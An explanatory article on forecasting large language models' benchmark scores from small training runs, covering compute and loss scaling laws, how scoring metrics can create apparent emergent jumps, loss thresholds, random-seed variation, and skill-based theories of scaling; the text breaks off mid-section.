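# Predicting the benchmark performance of large language models before training, and the problem of emergent abilities

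## What is being forecast, and what small models already predict well

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers improve these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, both of which raise the cost. The largest training runs are so expensive that a developer can usually afford only one attempt, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. Developers therefore need to forecast a large model's scores before training it, such as how many exam questions it will get right or how much of its code will run. They base the forecast on small models that follow the same recipe at perhaps a thousandth of the cost. Safety teams have a harder task, because they want to predict abilities that no earlier model had.

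A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, and small training runs are enough to estimate that curve. Scores on particular tests are harder to predict. Some stay at the level of random guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rise.

### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

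Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes, and a simple rule gives it to within a few per cent:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

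The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in text that was not in its training data. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.53 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 8% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 1.97 means about 14%.

### The loss law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than six orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In their fit, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, as long as data was not the bottleneck. They acknowledged that the curves must eventually flatten, because a power law approaches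 zero loss and text is never perfectly predictable.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and put the flattening into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because often more than one word could come next. A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. The five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs, and they depend on the dataset and the network's design.

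Their own published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), working from 240 data points that they recovered from a figure in the original paper, and traced the trouble to an optimiser that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed exponents. Their corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

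The table shows how the terms behave when numbers are put in. Its last row uses the size of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 8.4 × 10^21 | 0.357 | 0.075 | 2.25 |
| 8.4 billion | 167 billion | 8.4 × 10^21 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 2.15 |
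| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

In the second row, the small model is trained on seventy times as much text. Its data term nearly vanishes, but its parameter term stays the same, so even more text would not bring its loss below about 2.17. In the third row, a larger model trained on less text with the same compute reaches a lower loss.

The correction also shows that two curves can agree on small runs but differ when extrapolated to the target. For the model in the first row, the unrounded 2022 constants and the corrected ones both give 2.53. For the model in the last row, at 4,900 times the compute, the 2022 constants give 1.92 and the corrected ones give 1.97. That difference of 0.05 is a third of the model's remaining distance from the floor E.

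### How many tokens per parameter

For a fixed amount of compute, a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens. With the constants above, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this optimal ratio depends on compute only through the difference between the exponents a and b, which are almost equal, so the ratio hardly changes as compute grows. With the corrected constants, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by only about 16%.

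This reversed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using most of any new compute to make models larger. Under their advice, a tenfold larger compute budget would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed it, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error partly to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the size of the adjustments shrinks during training) for runs of every length, which made the short runs look worse than necessary. The earlier study had also relied on much smaller models. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their own advice at full scale, with the same compute budget that DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Their model,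 Chinchilla, was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. A scaling law can fit its own small runs very well and still lead to bad choices for the large run if the small runs share a flaw.

Developers now routinely train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises training compute, but a finished model also uses about 2N operations for every token it processes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer reaches the same loss with 17% less total compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaling law that also includes the compute used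 to generate many answers to each question. Under this law, the best choice is a much smaller model with much longer training, though all the models used to fit it had fewer than a billion parameters.

The research organisation Epoch AI documents this practice in *training tokens per parameter*, a table that runs to July 2025. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in its family, on 39 tokens per parameter and Llama 3-70B on 214, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 554. The ratio is ambiguous for some recent models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter, but 484 per active parameter. Among models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

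The target run therefore often lies outside the conditions under which the best-known constants hold. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They took only one model size to 10,000, and its loss was still falling there. But when they fitted the law only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much additional text would lower the loss at the extreme ratios. The 2.25 in the second row of the table, at 1,400 tokens per parameter, is probably too optimistic for that reason.

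### From loss to a test score

Buyers and safety teams look at a model's benchmark scores rather than its loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which anyone can score a finished model, and scoring rules vary between benchmarks.

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks one of a few given answers, often based on the probabilities it assigns to them. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

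Exact-match scoring applies when the model has to write the answer itself. The output has to match the reference answer character for character, or nearly so, and a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as gibberish. Chance accuracy is practically zero.

For programming tasks, the scorer runs the code against a set of tests, and the code must pass all of them. Because it is easy to sample several programs from the same model, researchers often report pass@k, the share of items solved at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts. Roberts and colleagues stress that this formula holds for each item but not for the benchmark average. If a benchmark has two items, one with a 20% chance per attempt and one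 that the model never solves, the average chance is again 10%, but pass@10 is only about 45%.

Loss and benchmark scores generally move together. Across their 47 models, Sardana and colleagues found that loss was closely related to the average score on a broad set of benchmarks. The relation was looser for single categories of tests, partly because the smaller models did little better than guessing on many of them. Individual scores can fall even when the average rises. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%, at equal training compute, but Chinchilla did worse in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%).

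### Emergence

The hardest scores to forecast are those that stay flat over a long range of compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have. On a chart of score against compute, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and are well above chance beyond it.

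One of their examples is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several factors of ten in compute, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose at a larger scale, 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP. The threshold therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower it.

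MMLU is another benchmark on which small models' scores did not predict those of larger ones. Models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better on average than guessing, which scores 25%. Those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. A forecaster with only the smaller models' results would have predicted that scores would stay at 25%, which is more than 40 points below what Chinchilla achieved.

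Wei and colleagues also conclude from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true of extrapolating the flat score, but the loss suggests that smaller models improve steadily before the score rises, and so contain usable signs of what is coming. By the corrected formula, increasing training compute from 1.2 × 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP at the optimal ratio lowers the calculated loss from 2.53 to about 2.14, while MMLU accuracy stays at the level of guessing if the reported pattern holds. Going from there to Chinchilla lowers the calculated loss by only another 0.17, but MMLU accuracy rises to 67.6%.

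Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on the tasks themselves. For six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, they measured the models' error on the correct answers alongside the official score. The error was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance, but it did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise.

The scoring rule might explain these jumps. Exact match gives no credit to a nearly right answer, so it could make steady progress look sudden. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it incomplete at best, because several of their jumps, including the one on MMLU, occur on tests where the model only has to choose between given answers.

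## Choosing the score: how a metric can create a jump

A written answer usually runs to several tokens, and exact match requires every one of them to be right. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that an error on one token does not affect the chance of an error on the next. The model then gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

p × p × … × p = p^L

With L = 10, a model that gets 80% of tokens right scores about 11% on exact match. At 90% it scores 35%, at 95% it scores 60%, and at 99% it scores 90%. This 19-point gain in token accuracy raises exact match by almost 80 points. A similar gain in token accuracy, from 50% to 70%, raises exact match only from 0.1% to 2.8%.

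In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo combined this formula with the scaling law for loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p equals e^(−loss), and the exact-match score equals e^(−L × loss). The table applies this to ten-token answers, using invented numbers in which the loss halves each time compute grows tenfold.

| Relative compute | Task loss per token | Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match |
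|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | below 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss follows a perfect power law throughout. Exact match stays close to zero over the first hundredfold increase in compute and then climbs to 61% over the next thousandfold. A forecaster who looked only at exact match in the first three rows would expect a very low score in the last row.

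When answers are longer, the score rises at a larger scale. To score the same on a 100-token answer, the model needs a tenth of the loss per token, which in this example takes about 2,100 times as much compute. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that if k parts of an answer must all be right, progress becomes visible at a scale k^(1/a) times as large, where a is the exponent of the power law.

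Small test sets make the curve look even more abrupt. In the second row the model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would very probably score exactly zero on a test with 200 items. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution.

They also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than p^L implies. The formula explains the shape of the curve, but it is too crude for calculating a particular model's score.

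### Multiple choice has a threshold too

The p^L formula does not cover the multiple-choice jumps that Wei and colleagues pointed to, but multiple-choice scoring also discards information. An item counts as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability of those listed, and as wrong otherwise, however close the probabilities were.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect using a hidden score z that grows smoothly with scale s, as z = a log s + b. The benchmark records 1 when z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold even though z keeps growing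 smoothly. The score on a whole benchmark jumps in this way if many of its items cross their thresholds at about the same scale.

### Tests on existing models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, one of the best-known cases of emergence. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two worked examples and then had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the larger sizes.

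The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this score the models improved gradually with size. They also generated more test questions, and on the larger test even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. Four models are limited evidence that a curve is smooth, but because both scores were applied to identical outputs, the difference between the two curves must come from the scoring.

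Next they surveyed BIG-Bench. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated a number that is large when the total change in score is big compared with the typical change between consecutive model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list Jason Wei annotated by hand, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39, and two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric, since these are two of the most common ways to score a benchmark.

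A check on Google's LaMDA models is more convincing because it kept the tasks and models fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives to the options and the ideal probabilities, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

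"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that a few BIG-Bench curves will probably jump by chance, because there are so many of them. The benchmark has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes close to 90,000 combinations (the paper's own figure is about a million).

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. A jump appeared when they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff. They produced similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten digits and characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

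The choice of metric alone can therefore produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it produced every jump in language models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both report that some jumps remain after a change of metric.

### From log-probability to accuracy

If thresholds were the only obstacle, a continuous score such as the Brier score would make multiple-choice benchmarks easy to forecast. It does not, according to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They took five families of published models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed the calculation that leads from a model's probabilities to its accuracy:

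1. The model assigns a log-probability to the correct option, out of everything it could write at that point.
2. Exponentiating the log-probability gives a probability.
3. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The item counts as right if the correct option has the largest share.

For every item, the study measured how strongly the score at each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step left rank correlations unchanged, because exponentiating keeps the models in the same order. After the third step, only 40% of items were still above 0.75, and the fourth step lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

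Part of the last drop in correlation is unavoidable because a single item's accuracy is either 0 or 1. Even an item that flips once from wrong to right and never flips back can reach a rank correlation of only about 0.87. The loss at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation, is more serious because the correct option's share is still continuous.

The following example, with invented probabilities, shows their effect. Option A is correct, and the remaining probability in each row is on text other than the four options.

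| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Task loss on A | A's share of the four | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 3.91 | 29% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Medium | 10% | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.30 | 29% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Large | 30% | 38% | 4% | 3% | 1.20 | 40% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Largest | 45% | 40% | 3% | 2% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.45 | 1 |

From the small model to the large one, the probability of the correct option, A, rises fifteenfold, but accuracy stays at zero because B is still more probable. Between the small and medium models, A's probability does not change, and the Brier score gets worse (lower is better). In the largest model, A's probability rises modestly again, and the answer becomes correct. No one could have predicted the model size at which this happens by extrapolating the A column alone, because it also depends on how B's probability changes.

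Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give an even simpler case. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. Its answer is right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. The task loss is the same in both cases.

In the models studied, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together with compute. A plausible reason is that, as models improve, they learn what kind of answer fits before they learn which answer is correct. But the relation was loose. Among items whose correct option had the same probability, the probability of the incorrect options varied by several orders of magnitude.

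Such variation does not cancel out in the usual way over hundreds of items, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is strong enough to compete with the correct answer. The average probability on wrong options is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the whole benchmark. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option of each item, but they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends. They also analyzed complete model families that had already been trained, and did not test a forecast.

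This result qualifies the earlier LaMDA finding. Switching to the Brier score can remove a visible jump from a benchmark's average curve, but the curve can still be hard to extrapolate because the Brier score, like accuracy, depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. The task loss on the correct answer does not have this problem.

### What a forecaster gains from a continuous score

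A continuous score registers improvement in models that still get every item wrong, and it fluctuates less. A common choice is bits per byte, the task loss in bits divided by the length of the correct answer in bytes. Dividing by length makes answers of different lengths comparable.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of switching to bits per byte on 30 benchmarks. It defined a benchmark's signal as the spread of scores among models with similar compute, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over its last saved versions. For example, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge varied by up to 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 versions. Switching to bits per byte raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short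 programming tasks. It also reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 73% of the benchmarks. Forecasters still have to convert the predicted bits per byte into the score that matters, which is the second step of the forecast.

More recent work also finds the continuous score smoother. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters) for three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on individual tasks varied a lot from one saved version of a model to the next. Bits per byte generally gave clearer trends, and where its curve had a clear minimum, the batch size at that minimum closely matched the best one by pretraining loss.

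The gain can be very large when the small models are far from solving the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) scores small models on how well their token predictions match an expert-written solution. A model that cannot solve a problem can still partly follow someone else's reasoning. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, the best of these scores correctly predicted the better of two training datasets more than 85% of the time. Benchmark scores needed over a tenth of the target compute, roughly 10,000 times as much, to do as well. However, a forecaster can rank two datasets correctly without knowing what score either will produce.

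The best continuous score also changes with scale. *DataDecide* (2025), another study of how to choose training data with small models, finds that the probability of the correct answer works as well as any other score at most small scales. Accuracy and the scores that penalise probability on wrong options tend to overtake it at scales within a factor of ten of the target compute. This fits the four-option example. While a model is mostly learning what an answer looks like, the probabilities of the wrong options add little but noise. Once it is close to solving the items, the result depends on how the probability of the correct option compares with those of the wrong ones.

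### The objection that users care about accuracy

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics of emergence, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a metric that gives partial credit, but thinks they still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not show much about whether the model can add.

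This is a good argument for forecasting exact match, but a weaker one against using a continuous score along the way. Wei himself says that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it allowed people to predict the score they care about, though he had seen no substantial evidence that it could when he wrote. It can in the ten-token example, where extending the power law from the losses in the first three rows correctly predicts the 37% in the fifth. But converting token accuracy to exact match magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects 95% of tokens to be right and the true figure is 93%, the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 48%.

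Windows on Theory raises a harder problem. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a chain of steps that must all succeed, and nobody may know how to divide such a task into predictable parts before a model has solved it. L is the length of the answer in an addition problem, but it has no obvious equivalent in a week of software work. We therefore may not be able to predict which tasks the next model will complete, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

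*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the choice between two similar metrics depends on how usefulness changes as measured capability rises. A program that fails one test may be worthless in an automated system but still save a programmer an hour, so accuracy is not always the right target. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo knew of no study that had measured whether people's own judgements of quality have similar thresholds.

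### A procedure for choosing a score

1. Write down the score on which the decision depends, and ask whether a partly right answer has any value in that use. Keep this score as the target of the forecast, even if it is a thresholded one.
2. Work out how the target score follows from the model's probabilities. Note how many tokens or steps must all be right, or how many options compete.
3. Record a continuous score alongside it. For written answers, use the task loss on a reference answer, in bits per byte. For multiple choice, save the probability of every option, including the wrong ones, because accuracy depends on them.
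4. Check the resolution and the noise before reading anything into a flat curve. For a 95% chance of seeing even one success at a true rate of 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 items. Scoring the last several saved versions of each small model shows how much the score moves by itself.
5. Check on published models of larger size that the continuous score and the target score improve together, and fix the choice before looking at the results of the new small models. With dozens of metrics available, it is easy to find one that makes any curve look smooth, or any curve jump.

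## Finding out whether a jump remains when the metric is changed

Some jumps remain after a change of metric. If the models do no better than guessing up to some point, a continuous score will be as flat as accuracy before it, and the forecaster has to find out where that point is.

### Comparing models at equal loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such points by plotting benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same architecture, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested saved versions about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained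 on at most 500 billion tokens. The team used 12 test datasets, half English and half Chinese.

On all 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. The scores of different models did not fall on one curve when plotted against compute, and the loss law explains why. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, it predicts that a 7-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 95 billion tokens, or 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and three and a half times as much compute. An ability that appears at a fixed loss will therefore appear at different amounts of compute in the two models.

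On eight of the datasets, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and the meaning of pronouns, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues express this as

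score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f(L) grows as the loss L falls. With the amount of data fixed, the loss depends on the number of parameters as L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/α)

which matches the definition of emergence by Wei and colleagues.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the number of models suggests, because all 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four datasets and only the three long runs show where the scores start to rise. The four datasets are also two kinds of test in two languages, so their agreement on 2.2 is less surprising. Du and colleagues checked the link between loss and scores on Meta's LLaMA models, using values read off published charts, and most points fell on one trend. But those charts covered question answering and common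 sense, so they support loss as a predictor without testing the threshold.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous scores. The probability of the correct option began to rise only once the loss had fallen to the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but this required no knowledge of the answers. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and the models did not get below it until their loss reached the threshold.

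This casts some doubt on the LaMDA check, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published values had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than giving every option equal probability, and the ability still appeared late.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" scored GSM8K only by exact match, not with a continuous score, so some of the flatness in those results may come from the metric. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the paper's own text and tokeniser, since both affect the loss. The paper also warns that larger models may not have further thresholds of this kind.

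### Different results from the same recipe

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In one experiment, small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, the scores at many sizes fell into a low group and a high group.

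The most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. The two results are related. If a share q of runs succeeds with an average score of s and the rest score zero, the average over all runs is q × s. The table uses invented numbers with s = 90%. Its last two columns are ladders, which are series of models trained with the same recipe at increasing sizes, with one run per size.

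| Size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Ladder A | Ladder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Someone who trained ladder A would report a sudden ability at size 4, although the success rate rose only from 60% to 80% there. Someone who trained ladder B would see the ability appear, disappear and reappear. Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and nearly straight curves when they changed only the random seed.

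Model size still affected whether runs succeeded. Single-layer networks, however wide, always failed on the longer numbers, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A forecaster with one run per size would probably overestimate the model size the task needs.

The researchers rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous counterpart of exact match because one bad token is enough to give the whole answer a bad score. The scores still fell into two groups, so exact-match scoring had not caused the split.

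Repeating the full training of a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 smaller models scored close to zero. With 10%, some scored near zero and others scored 25% or above. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. The larger model reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture. The loss on the MMLU answers also fell into separate groups, while the general training loss varied smoothly from run to run.

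The jump in this MMLU experiment is different from the one in the scaling literature. Models that scored near zero were failing to give a valid answer, and guessing scores 25% once a model answers in the right format. The jump that Du and colleagues studied starts at 25%. Zhao and colleagues think models' scores on MMLU rise suddenly because they learn the format. That explanation fits poorly with the results on RACE, a reading-comprehension test that Du and colleagues presented in a similar multiple-choice format, where scores rose smoothly from the start.

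A smaller experiment more closely resembled ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a wrong rule based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because the networks had learned the wrong rule. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70% because the networks followed neither rule consistently.

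These results limit what loss can predict, because two runs can have almost the same average loss and still differ completely in a narrow skill that affects very few tokens. However, the three long runs of Du and colleagues all started to improve on MMLU at the same loss, which would be unlikely if luck had played a large part in the jump. Three runs are too few to be sure, and nobody yet knows how often a full-scale pretraining run fails to acquire an ability that another run of the same recipe would have acquired.

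### Skills learned one at a time

If jumps in ability are real, there has to be some way for them to coexist with a smooth overall loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

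p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

Here p(k) is the chance that the k-th most common skill helps with a randomly chosen token. A model that has learned the first n skills still pays for all the others, and adding up their contributions gives

L(n) ≈ E + K / n^α

with K a constant. The average loss is smooth because it sums over a great many small jumps. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α. If a model must also see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, a skill used a tenth as often needs ten times as much data.

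Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which each input named one of 500 subtasks and then gave 100 random bits. The network had to work out whether the sum of three of those bits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. The average loss fell along a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, with the more frequent subtasks generally dropping first.

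Real language models fit this account only loosely. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a published family of different sizes, on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can account for this if most tokens depend on several skills, but then it is hard to distinguish from a smooth process, which the team accepts might be the simpler explanation. They also point out that with one run per size, a sharp drop on a single token could be noise.

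They then tried to identify the skills directly by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups on which the smallest Pythia model used its parameters similarly. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite a few others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal.

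According to the theory, a benchmark score will jump if the skills it needs are about equally common in the training text, and rise gradually if some are common and others rare. In principle, a forecaster could estimate when an ability will appear from how often it would help a model predict the training text, but this requires knowing what the skills are.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

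Many benchmark items require more than one skill. If an item needs t skills, and a model applies each correctly with probability s, independently of the others, it solves the item with probability s^t. This is the exact-match formula with skills in place of tokens. The nearest equivalent to giving credit for single tokens is to test each suspected skill with its own small benchmark.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) predict more gradual improvement, without assuming that a model succeeds or fails at each skill independently. In their framework, every short piece of text requires a random handful of skills, and multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood the text. They assume that errors on these questions closely track the excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor E.

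Suppose that a model misunderstands a certain share of the texts. Joining the texts in pairs at most doubles the share that contains a mistake, and halving the excess loss brings it back to where it was. Each joined text now exercises twice as many skills, which one can count as pairs. The general result is

guaranteed competence at groups of t skills, with excess loss δ/t = guaranteed competence at single skills, with excess loss δ

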